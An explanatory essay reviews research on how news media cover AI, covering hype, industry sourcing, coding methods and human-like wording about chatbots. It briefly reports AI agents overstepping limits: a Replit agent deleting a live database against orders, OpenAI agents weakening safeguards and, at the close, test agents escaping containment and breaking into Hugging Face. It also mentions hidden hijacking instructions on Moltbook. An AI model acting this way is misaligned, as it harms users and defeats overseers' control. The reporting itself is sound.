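*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines news coverage from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after, a period that includes the LaMDA, ChatGPT and Sydney stories. The articles come from 18 of the most-visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), including the BBC, Fox News and the Daily Mail. Sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times, are excluded. With duplicates removed, the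 sample contains 5,846 articles that mention AI, with 49,120 sentences about it.

A program then labelled the sentences with semantic frames, which in linguistics are typical situations with roles to fill, not frames in the journalistic sense. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the situation is a warning and the artists are the speakers. With these labels the researchers could count how often AI appeared near words of danger, and how often "AI" filled a role such as thinker or speaker. Two people also read and coded samples by hand.

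| Measure | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Mentions of "AI" per article | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Sampled danger sentences with AI as the source of danger (first coder, second coder) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
| Sentences in which "AI" thinks, knows, speaks or similar | 190 (3.22%) | 1,011 (2.33%) |
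| Articles that mention AGI | 15 (about 1.9%) | 100 (about 1.9%) |

The paper's abstract describes a tenfold rise in attention, but the monthly averages show a rise of a little over sixfold. The smaller figure is close to that in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), which found 5.16 times as many AI headlines in ten European and American newspapers over almost the same period.

The shift towards danger is the firmest finding apart from the rise in volume. Warnings' share of the frames tripled. The two coders agreed on more than 75% of the danger sentences, and each found roughly twice as many as before that presented AI as the threat rather than, say, a tool against fraud. Some of the new dangers were specific, such as cheating in exams and more convincing email scams. But the share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and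 from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. A reader who sees only "the dangers of AI" cannot tell whether the writer means a chatbot that helps a swindler or a machine acting on its own.

Human-like descriptions of AI rose more than fivefold in absolute terms after the launch, even though their share fell. The share fell partly because one type of sentence became much rarer. More than a fifth of the earlier human-like descriptions resembled "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50", about celebrity pictures from the image generators of 2022. The count also included only sentences that described "AI" by that name in human terms, so it missed phrases such as "ChatGPT thinks". When Ryazanov and colleagues looked at ChatGPT separately, its most common roles mostly involved communicating, such as receiving a request or replying to one. The coders agreed only about 60% to 65% of the time on the human-like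 sentences, and the one trained in computer science was much more likely to see an ordinary technical term where the social scientist saw a human comparison. Other measures are needed to establish how often journalists use words for mental states to describe AI.

Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused every change. Image generators had arrived only months earlier, and LaMDA was in the news in the first weeks of the sample, so the "before" period already included major AI news. Quotations also became more common, and mentions of chief executives, ministers and other leaders rose from about 0.6% to 1.1% of all frames. The researchers think a commercial launch may have worsened the press's existing dependence on industry voices.

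*An Alien in the Newsroom* adds a measure closer to autonomy. It scored headlines for "AI anxiety", the impression that AI is opaque and independent of people, using features such as whether AI is the grammatical subject and whether the headline is clickbait. The score rose by 61% in regional papers and fell by 7% in national ones. The size of those changes is doubtful because the features are rather loosely related to one another, but the gap suggests that both the technology and a newspaper's habits and resources affect its headlines.

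*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) found calmer coverage, with a mostly neutral to positive tone in 24,827 English-language articles up to November 2023. Part of the difference comes from the sample, because about one in eight items came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mainly distribute companies' press releases, and companies rarely describe their own products as dangerous.

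Ryazanov and colleagues left open whether the shift towards danger in news coverage would last. Freethink's columnist thought the mood had since moved towards opportunity, but *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) still describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news narratives.

### From answering to acting

ChatGPT's mistakes in 2022 were wrong sentences, which did no harm until somebody relied on them. An agent has tools, such as a browser, an email account or access to a company's files, so its mistakes can be actions. News language had to change as a result. Reporters naturally write that a chatbot "said" or "wrote" something, but they may need verbs like "bought", "sent" or "deleted" for an agent.

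In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote on X that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. Reports that the agent had deleted the data were accurate, and calling the event a "tool malfunction" would have understated it. But many reports also repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" as though it were a witness's account. When someone asks a language model why it did something, it writes a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with what caused the action.

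Reporters covering Moltbook in early 2026 had the opposite problem, because the AI agents there talked a great deal but did little. Moltbook is a discussion site where only AI agents may post and people may only watch. Some agents appeared to want private, encrypted channels. One science website ran the headline "A social network for AI threatens a 'total purge' of humanity", and a technology site reported that an AI was calling on others to invent a secret language.

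Kahn asked Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind Facebook's bots, who felt the same story was repeating. But Kahn points out that the causes differed. Facebook's bots developed their shorthand because it helped them in training. The models on Moltbook had already been trained and did not learn from what they posted. Their training data included a lot of science fiction and Reddit posts, and a bot on a site for bots writes what such a bot would probably write. Kahn understates how much trial-and-error training language model developers were using by then, but this does not affect his main point, since none of it took place on Moltbook. People were also involved. One researcher looked into the three most viral screenshots about private channels, linked two of them to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

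The site was dangerous for more ordinary reasons. The agents could run software on their owners' computers, and one analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. The security firm Wiz found an open database with 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. An agent that empties someone's inbox because of a hidden instruction does real damage, whether or not it has any intentions. The headlines about a purge focused on the agents' posts and overlooked these capabilities.

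Good reporting on agents therefore distinguishes what the system wrote, what it changed, and which permissions a person had given it, as Kahn's article does. Researchers have counted mentions of dangers and uses of human-like verbs, but apparently not how often reports make this distinction, so it is unclear from these cases which practice is usual. The distinction matters more now that some agents do break rules, like the two at OpenAI that weakened safeguards, and journalists disagree about whether "rogue" is a fair word for them.

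### How reports used the term "AGI"

Ryazanov and colleagues expected mentions of AGI to become more common after ChatGPT, but the share of articles mentioning it stayed at about 1.9%. Readers would still have seen the term more often, because the number of articles grew so much. In the coverage the researchers describe, "AGI" meant a hypothetical human-level or superhuman machine, and "AI" meant everything else, including simple single-purpose programs.

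That left reporters without a common word for ChatGPT, which could do many things but fell well short of human ability overall. A low count of "AGI" does not mean that few articles exaggerated generality. In 2023 the Financial Times ran an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth on the race to "God-like AI", and it was the most-read story on the site that day. The count also ends in May 2023 and leaves out subscription newspapers, which publish much of the detailed reporting on AI companies.

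Critics disagree about how reporters should treat the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, which called AGI "purely a marketing term" that companies use to make new products stand out. On that view, a journalist who repeats the term helps advertise those products. A journalist writing for Nieman Lab worries instead that newsrooms are taking AGI as lightly as they took climate change after the scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about it in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because climate scientists could say what they were measuring, while AI researchers have not agreed on what would count as AGI.

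In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, so Huang is hardly a neutral judge. The headline of Kahn (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, put the claim in quotation marks and continued, "But no one can agree on what that means." Someone who read only the headline would have known that this was Huang's opinion and that the term was in dispute.

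## Does the press mostly hype AI?

Many people who study AI journalism think it does. Nielsen, then director of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, concluded in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that AI news tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. He also reports that many technologists privately complain of the opposite, a relentlessly negative press obsessed with "killer robots", though some articles support each view.

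Researchers have tried to answer this question by counting, but their results conflict. One team found in 2018 that British coverage largely followed industry, while another found that three leading American newspapers expressed disappointment in AI more often than hype in 2021 and 2022. Much of the conflict comes from which years and newspapers the researchers chose and how they defined "hype".

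### How researchers turn articles into percentages

To build a sample for a content analysis, researchers choose outlets and dates, search an archive for words such as "artificial intelligence", and discard articles that barely concern AI. How strictly they filter determines what counts as "AI coverage" in the results. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, kept an article only if the archive listed AI among its main subjects and its title or first paragraph dealt with AI. That left 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal.

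Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, collected 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian and the technology sites Wired and Gizmodo. They kept any article that used the term twice, or once in the title or short description. This looser rule let in many articles about culture. Their software sorted the articles into groups, and the largest, with 691 articles, had "robot", "fiction" and "novel" among its most typical words. A review of a novel about robots could affect the tone of "AI news" in this study but would probably not have been included in the other study.

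Vicsek and colleagues' codebook, the list of questions that coders answer about every article and the rules for answering them, had 40 variables. Three graduate students recorded, among other things, whether an article mentioned benefits or costs of AI and which of the two dominated. A benefit counted whether the article presented it as possible or as certain, unless the article called it unlikely. "AI may one day catch cancers early" and "AI catches cancers early" therefore both count as a benefit. This rule is sensible for measuring tone, but it means the codebook cannot identify articles that present a forecast as a present fact.

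Researchers then check whether different people apply the codebook in the same way. The simplest measure is the percentage of articles on which two coders agree, but it can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two coders look for hype in 100 articles. Neither finds any in 90 articles, both find it in 2, and they disagree about 8. They agree on 92% of the articles, but two people who ticked "hype" this rarely would agree on about 89% by chance.

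Krippendorff's alpha, the measure that both teams used, corrects for this. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement that chance would produce, then subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders in the example score 1 − 8/11.3, or about 0.3, so they cannot reliably recognise hype. Vicsek and colleagues' coders generally scored above 0.80. A score that high shows that the coders understood the rules in the same way, but the rules could still measure the wrong thing.

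Thousands of articles are too many to read closely, so larger studies use software for much of the work. Nguyen and Hekman used a program to group articles that shared distinctive words, then named each group, for example "A.I. & Governance". A second program searched for phrases that signal a risk, such as "privacy" for surveillance. As a check, two people coded 210 articles by hand, and their choice of main frame matched the software's 90% of the time. Word lists are fast and consistent, but they cannot easily distinguish an article that warns about privacy from one that calls the worry exaggerated.

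For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman searched twelve English-language news outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including some about the airline Air India. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the three main topics of each article and kept the 8,924 that had AI among them. On 100 articles labelled by people, this filter scored 0.85, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. They then had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini each state the moral of every article and reduce it to a few keywords.

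The wording of a question can change a model's answer, so Piper and Pearman chose at random among eight versions. Results also varied by model. Human raters judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords at least moderately relevant, compared with 82% of Gemini's, and the two models' rankings of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly.

### Industry supplies the occasion

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, is the best-known evidence that industry leads press coverage of AI. It analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, ranging from running shoes to brain preservation, and one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Of the unique sources, 33% came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

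People often misquote the 33% as a share of articles. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), a press release for the same factsheet, said that a third of articles "were based on industry sources". But the 33% is a share of unique sources, and each person counts once, however many articles quote them. If ten articles quote the same chief executive and each also quotes a different professor, industry supplies one of eleven unique sources but appears in every article.

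In Vicsek and colleagues' American sample, 155 of the 208 articles (75%) cited somebody who worked for a business. Experts from outside companies appeared in 64%, politicians or officials in 17%, and activists in 4%. The British 33% measures something different from this share of articles, so the two figures cannot show which country's press relied more on industry.

An article prompted by a product launch may still be sceptical, but Brennen and Nielsen found that outlets often amplified companies' self-interested claims and presented AI as a competent answer to public problems, from cancer to renewable energy. Journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution. These findings are judgements from reading the articles, and they support the charge of hype more directly than the 60% figure does.

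*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, in which the same three researchers describe pseudo-AGI, examines how reporters create such expectations. It uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts make certain ideas seem natural, and identifies two techniques, choosing sources and offering comparisons. A reporter who asks only the maker of a cancer-screening program about the future of medicine will get only the maker's view. Comparing AI to electricity implies that the screening program, a translation tool and a warehouse robot are all one force that will spread everywhere. Vicsek and colleagues also found comparisons to electricity, and even fire, in American articles that used hype rhetoric.

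In principle, a newspaper could print a hundred accurate reports on single-task systems, call each system "AI", and leave readers expecting one technology that can do all hundred things. Pseudo-AGI is therefore the finding in this literature that bears most directly on generality. Close reading can show that this pattern exists, but not how many articles contribute to it or how many readers get that impression.

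Other research supports the view that industry leads press coverage of AI. Nielsen cites a Canadian report, which found that technology news was mostly optimistic and that established outlets carried "very few critical voices", and a review of 30 studies, most of which found positive evaluations and an economic framing. Nielsen helped to write the British factsheet, so his article partly defends his own findings. He also acknowledges that most of the studies predate the boom in generative AI.

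### A year of disappointment in three newspapers

Vicsek and colleagues define hype more strictly than most critics do. They require both hype rhetoric (language of revolutions, breakthroughs and superlatives that raises expectations) and a rise in the amount of coverage. They reserve the term "massive-scale hype" for cases in which the topic also takes up a large part of all news.

Vicsek and colleagues studied July 2021 to June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. AI coverage in the three newspapers had peaked in 2019 and then fallen, so the year did not meet the second part of the definition when compared with the years on either side. It would have met it when compared with the early 2010s, and they admit that the answer depends on the baseline. The findings on language were clearer. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment rhetoric, and disappointment was clearly the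 more common of the two. Hype usually took up a sentence or two and was connected to people from the companies involved, while disappointment sometimes ran through a whole article, including the headline. For example, a 2021 New York Times piece on IBM's Watson said that "the grand visions of the past are gone".

The newspapers mostly wrote about AI as an ordinary technology. Ninety per cent of the 208 articles focused on the present. More than half mentioned technical shortcomings, and more than half said that some AI system worked well. Only five raised fears of mass job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and articles that used them tended to criticise the ideas as unrealistic.

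Overall, 46% of articles were mainly about benefits and 37% mainly about costs. That result depends heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which published 100 of the 208 articles and was by far the most positive of the three newspapers. In the Journal, 58% of articles were mainly about benefits, against 38% in the New York Times and 29% in the Washington Post. Without the Journal, 46% of articles were mainly about costs and 34% mainly about benefits. If each newspaper counts equally, the two are almost level, at 42% for benefits and 40% for costs. Coverage was slightly positive across all the articles combined, but that description doesn't fit any one of the three newspapers.

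The clearest pattern was in whom reporters cited. Vicsek and colleagues called a source invested if that person had a stake in the AI product under discussion. This included university researchers describing their own systems, since a professor may need a system to succeed as much as a company does.

| Whom the article cites | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
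| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The table cannot show that consulting an outside source turns a positive story into a critical one, because an article's subject influences both its tone and its sources. A reporter covering a product launch calls the maker, while one covering a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error calls the victim's lawyer. The groups are also small, and the 12% amounts to five articles. Vicsek and colleagues found that reporters could be critical without outside sources. Among New York Times articles that cited only invested people, 38% still focused mainly on costs, because the journalists raised objections themselves. In the Wall Street Journal, the figure was 7%.

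Politicians and officials were more critical than the earlier research suggests. Of the 35 articles that cited them, 63% were mainly about costs and 14% mainly about benefits. Former employees, such as Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired as co-lead of its ethical AI team, also tended to appear in critical articles.

Although their coverage was cautious, the newspapers were more hopeful about the future than about the present. About two in five articles compared the two, and the great majority of these predicted improvement in at least some respects. Articles that cited only invested sources were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as those that cited only people without a stake.

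### Worried, but sure that AI is coming

Coverage can be critical and still accept a large claim about AI. Magalhães and Smit read AI articles published between June 2020 and September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less outright promotion than critics had alleged. They repeatedly found a pattern they call "open-ended technological inevitability". The articles treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and described governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

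Magalhães does not think this excuses journalists. He argues that newspapers serve the interests of the large technology companies when they present AI as inevitable, and that reporters should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Someone who does not share his politics can still accept the first point, because a company that wants customers to adopt its product quickly has little to fear from an article that calls the product dangerous but unstoppable.

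A technology can spread widely without being general, though. The barcode does one job, and shops around the world use it. An article may be right that AI's spread is inevitable without addressing whether any one system can do many things.

Ranieri was more critical of Folha in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 104 articles from Folha and its rival O Globo. He judged their coverage superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. Both descriptions of Folha could be accurate, because Magalhães and Smit looked for the overall story across articles, while Ranieri asked whether readers got enough opposing views to form a judgement. A newspaper can report a three-year struggle between governments and companies while many of its individual articles quote only one side.

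### Is American coverage unusually gloomy?

Coverage also varies between countries. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 studies. In one, which covered twelve countries, newspapers in richer northern countries wrote about AI more negatively and emphasized regulation, ethics and jobs, while those in the global south more often presented it as an innovation that could help in areas such as health. In another, British newspapers expressed more worry about AI than Chinese and Indian ones. The researchers in these studies attributed the differences to journalistic culture or national politics, but comparing only AI articles cannot show whether a country's newspapers are more negative about AI in particular or about everything they cover.

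Piper and Pearman designed their study to separate the two. They compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that their filter had rejected, 1,000 for each of four regions: North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024.

North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral, with keywords such as "risk", "privacy" or "accountability". But North American articles were also more negative in general. According to the researchers' statistical model, a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. For the comparison articles on other subjects, the chance was 41% in North America and 15% to 25% elsewhere. North American newspapers were therefore less negative about AI than about other subjects.

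When Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, in effect comparing articles of similar sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out. They conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting in North America, but that sentiment does not explain a small part of it.

This is a better test than those in earlier studies, but it probably understates the concern that is specific to AI. A story's sentiment and its moral are not independent. A story about a voice-cloning fraud is negative because of the very thing it warns about, so adjusting for its negativity also removes some real worry about AI. Piper and Pearman say that their analysis cannot establish causation.

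The comparison articles are a rougher measure of how negative news is in general than they first appear. Both versions of the sentiment question in the paper's appendix ask how the story represents AI, and the appendix contains no separate question for the comparison articles. When a model answers that question about an article on a football club that mentions AI once, its answer may reflect the mood of the whole story or of that single mention.

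### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the researchers read | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brennen and Nielsen | Eight months of coverage in six British outlets, published in 2018 | Led by industry and often uncritical |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 articles in four British and American outlets, 2010 to May 2021 | More critical over time |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three American newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Benefits slightly ahead of costs; more disappointment than hype |
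| University of Manchester (Magalhães and Smit) | Three newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil, June 2020 to September 2023 | AI inevitable, its direction uncertain |
| *The Many Morals of AI* | 8,924 articles in twelve outlets from four regions, 2022 to September 2024 | More cautionary in North America, largely in line with its general negativity |

Several of these results could be true of different periods. Nguyen and Hekman followed the same four outlets for more than eleven years, so their study is the table's best evidence of change over time. The number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018. Articles about governance, such as regulation, rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the overall tone became more critical. Slightly more than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar,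 and false information. Biased data was the most common.

On that timeline, the British factsheet covers a period near the peak of a wave of interest in AI, and Vicsek and colleagues studied a low point. Ryazanov and colleagues, who found that warnings became more common after ChatGPT, studied the next wave. This sequence is plausible but unproven, because the studies also differ in country, outlets and method, and no team has applied one codebook to the same newspapers from 2018 to 2026. Graves-Sandriman (2026) proposes four common categories, which cover how news defines a technology, how new it seems, how people experience it and how writers evaluate it. Researchers could then compare coverage of AI with that of earlier technologies such as big data.

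Coverage can differ as much between outlets as between years. The Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post differed by 29 percentage points in the share of articles that were mainly about benefits, although they covered the same companies in the same twelve months. In Nguyen and Hekman's study, Gizmodo was the most positive outlet and the New York Times the most negative, though articles within each outlet varied much more than the outlets' averages did. The use of words for mental states also varies more by outlet than by region, according to *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*.

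Researchers also keep studying the same newspapers. The New York Times appears in four of the five non-British studies in the table, and Fast and Horvitz used only that paper. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) also covers it, along with the Wall Street Journal. These newspapers are easy to search and politicians read them, but they are a poor guide to local papers, television or the free news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues sampled.

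The evidence is also limited by language. Of the 55 studies that Sanguinetti reviewed, 23 looked only at media from English-speaking countries, and just ten compared countries or regions. Piper and Pearman's sample covers four regions but only in English. Its only sources for China are the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, and China Daily, a state newspaper that writes largely for foreigners. AI coverage in Chinese may be quite different, and the cheerful tone of a state newspaper is weak evidence of what the country's journalists would write independently. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, are among the few to have analysed news in two languages, English and Spanish.

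The remaining disagreement is about what counts as hype. The Pulitzer Center (2025), which supports journalism, uses the word for enthusiasm that rarely comes with a practical view of limits and ethical concerns. By that standard, neither the amount of coverage nor the use of superlatives matters. The nearest figure in Vicsek and colleagues' data is the 18% of articles that mentioned benefits but no costs. That is a minority, but a larger one than their finding of "no hype phase" suggests. Other researchers count exaggerated fears as hype along with exaggerated hopes, and they would find more hype after ChatGPT than before.

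*AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal Digital Journalism, treats hype as a system that spans newsroom norms, labour politics and the technology industry's rhetoric. On this view, a newspaper can take part in hype by treating every product launch as news, even if each article is sober. Counting grand phrases in articles could not test that claim.

The evidence supports a narrower criticism than "the press hypes AI". Companies supplied much of the news about AI and many of the people quoted, at least in Britain and North America, and articles that relied only on company sources were usually favourable. In the one year for which researchers have carefully counted grand promises, they were rare in the leading American newspapers.

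### Why tone does not measure accuracy

All of this concerns how favourable the coverage was. As with AlphaGo, a report's warm or alarming tone doesn't show whether it describes a system's abilities correctly. A made-up example shows how this affects the counts. A hospital buys a program that marks possible signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. In a trial, radiologists who used it found more cases than those who did not, but the program missed more cases in children than in adults.

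| Headline | Tone | Generality and autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray program helps hospital find more pneumonia | Benefit | Accurate |
| Hospital's new AI doctor beats the humans | Benefit | Overclaim |
| Pneumonia program misses more cases in children | Cost | Accurate |
| AI doctors to decide who gets treated | Cost | Overclaim |
| X-ray misses prove AI has no place in medicine | Cost | Dismissal |

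Suppose one newspaper printed only the two accurate headlines and another printed only the two overclaims. A content analysis of tone would rate them as equally balanced, because each printed one headline about a benefit and one about a cost. Yet readers of the second newspaper would believe that a program for marking X-rays was a doctor. The analysis would even count the "AI doctors" headline as evidence that the press is critical and cautious.

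The real figures have the same gap. Vicsek and colleagues' coders recorded whether an article mentioned AI's shortcomings, but had no way to record whether a shortcoming was real or whether a newer system had already overcome it. One New York Times article by Kevin Roose provided examples of both hype rhetoric ("will change the world") and a stated limitation (AI systems "can be clunky and erratic at times"). A coder can mark both statements without knowing whether either was fair.

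Measuring accuracy would require a different codebook. For each article, coders would have to record what the system had actually done in the test or event behind the story, the range of tasks the article said it could do, and who had directed the system. They would then compare the article with the evidence available when it was published. Graduate students could not do this from the articles alone. They would also need the research papers and product documents of the time, and enough technical knowledge to read them. Sanguinetti's list of research gaps includes images, other types of media, and the effects of coverage on public opinion, but not this kind of check.

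Language models might now make such a study practical, since Piper and Pearman have already used two to read thousands of articles. But a model would need to be given the old documents, or it might judge a 2019 article on GPT-2 by what later systems can do.

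## Do journalists write about AI as if it had a mind of its own?

Some do, though researchers who counted cases up to 2024 found it less common than critics of the press suggest. A reporter's verbs show more clearly than an article's tone how much autonomy the reporter attributes to a system. "The bank used a program to reject the loan" and "The AI decided to reject the loan" can describe the same event, but the second leaves out the bank.

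Reporters can make a program sound like a person in several ways, and each commits them to a different claim.

| Wording | Example | What the reporter is claiming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system as grammatical subject | "ChatGPT wrote the letter" | The program produced the text |
| Mentalistic wording, which gives the system mental states | "ChatGPT thinks the letter is too long" | The program holds an opinion |
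| The system as a free agent | "The chatbot went rogue and posted the letter" | The program broke away from the people in charge of it |

Making a program the subject of a sentence is normal English. People say that the oven burned the toast without thinking it meant to. Few listeners misunderstand "the printer thinks it's out of paper", because they know roughly what a printer is. Many are less sure about a chatbot that replies in fluent sentences. Wording that presents a system as a free agent implies the most autonomy, and people have used it even for systems that could barely act, as when they retold the Sydney conversation as a chatbot's attempt to end a marriage.

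### What the counts found

The most direct count is in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which Dennis Nguyen and Magdalena Wischnewski published in *AI & Society* in May 2026. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI from 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America, published between 2022 and 2024. Software picked out the 1,631 articles that centred on language models and found 2,188 sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject. Coders then judged whether the wording presented the model as an agent, using a dictionary of mental-state words to help identify mentalistic wording. Their Krippendorff's alpha scores, which measure agreement between coders, were 0.76 and 0.78, slightly below those of Vicsek and colleagues' coders.

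Of the 1,631 articles, 742 (45.5%) presented the technology as an agent, but only 144 (8.8%) used explicitly mentalistic wording. The coders found no article that described a language model as having feelings or experiences. The New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used mentalistic wording more than the other outlets.

Reporters also seldom said outright that a model was not an agent, doing so in only 6.19% of the 2,188 sentences (about 135). This low share is not a strong criticism of the reporting, because a sentence like "students use ChatGPT to draft essays" makes no claim of agency that needs denying.

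Not all of the 144 articles were credulous. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that some writers repeated companies' descriptions of their products, and others used mental verbs as familiar shorthand. Some criticized chatbots, for example by calling them "bullshitters", but that insult also treats the program as a person who doesn't care about the truth.

The answer depends heavily on which verbs count as implying a mind. Ryazanov and colleagues report that when news articles refer to text from a language model, they almost always present it as something the model "said" or "claimed". "Said" can be a neutral way to introduce a quotation, but "claimed" suggests a speaker who holds a view and may be hiding something. A researcher who counted both verbs would report far more human-like wording than one who counted only "thinks" and "wants".

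*AnthroScore* (2024) measures human-like portrayal without a list of verbs. It hides the system's name in a sentence and has a language model estimate whether a human pronoun, such as "she", or "it" fits the gap better. News headlines scored as more human-like than the abstracts of research papers, even when compared only with papers that the news articles had cited. Verbs typical of the most human-like headlines included "say", "beat" and "fool", while those typical of the least human-like included "use" and "build". A high score does not prove a mistake, since "AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol" is accurate and would probably score high.

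Two master's theses at Utrecht University examined human-like wording about AI. *When Algorithms 'Think'* (Verwilghen, 2025) compared two ways of finding it in news. A program that analysed grammar picked up sentences in which AI did something, while a method based on pronouns caught subtler metaphors, so a study that uses only one will miss some of this wording. *Tracing the Humanisation of AI* (de Haan, 2025) compared 23,000 news articles with 3.4 million tweets, mainly about ChatGPT, and found that people on Twitter used far more human-like wording than journalists.

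Journalists were writing about AI as a person before ChatGPT. *The AI doctor will see you now* examined health coverage in three British and American newspapers from 1980 to October 2019. In the first two decades, only pieces in the style of science fiction treated AI as a person. Other articles were more likely to call it a "brain", as headlines about the perceptron had. By 2019, treating AI as a person was the most common of the study's three frames, ahead of AI replacing doctors and AI outperforming them. The researchers describe their study as a first, qualitative look, so it is better evidence of when the habit spread than of how common it was.

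All these counts end in 2024 or earlier, when few reporters had AI agents to write about, so they don't measure how often the press now describes AI systems as rogue.

### Does the wording change whom readers blame?

Psychologists tested how grammar affects blame before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people one of two accounts of a tablecloth catching fire, in which either Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" or "the candle toppled". Readers blamed Mrs Smith more, and held her liable for more money, when she was the subject of the sentence. Another team later replicated the result.

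Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tried something similar with an invented chatbot, "Dr. A.I.", which recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", and then "made an error". In the instrument version, a company designed Dr. A.I. to give accurate advice, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated" by it. Each of 122 students at the University of South Carolina read one version, then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were from 1 to 100. They also rated their own experience with AI.

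| Who was responsible | Average rating, agent version | Average rating, instrument version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages barely differ, but they are a poor summary of the answers because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. Petersen and Almor therefore used a statistical model designed for ranked answers and took the students' experience into account. Less experienced students held the AI more responsible when they read the agent version, but more experienced students did not. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

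That pattern makes sense if people who don't know how a system works rely on the wording to explain it. It also resembles earlier results with robots. Factory workers found a robot more human-like when they read that during their lunch break "Paul waits patiently" than when they read that the machine "UR-5" was in idle mode. A later study found no such difference among technology students.

The finding about the company is less certain. In the statistical model, students who read the agent version held the company less responsible, and the effect was stronger among more experienced students. Petersen and Almor conclude that agent wording can help AI companies escape blame. But the company's raw average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agent version, so the conclusion depends on how the model adjusts for experience, and a larger study might not reproduce it.

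The experiment also can't show which words made the difference, because the agent version mixed "recommended" with mental verbs such as "tried" and "knew". Nearly all the students rated themselves as inexperienced, half of them at 10 or below, so the "more experienced" students were not experts. The result is a reason for reporters to name the company and what it did, especially since some companies have argued that they are not legally responsible for what their chatbots tell people. It is too small to show that news wording has changed how the public assigns blame.

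### "Rogue" agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found a way to communicate with one another, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reporters now had to explain actions that nobody had ordered, rather than ask whether an AI system could act at all.

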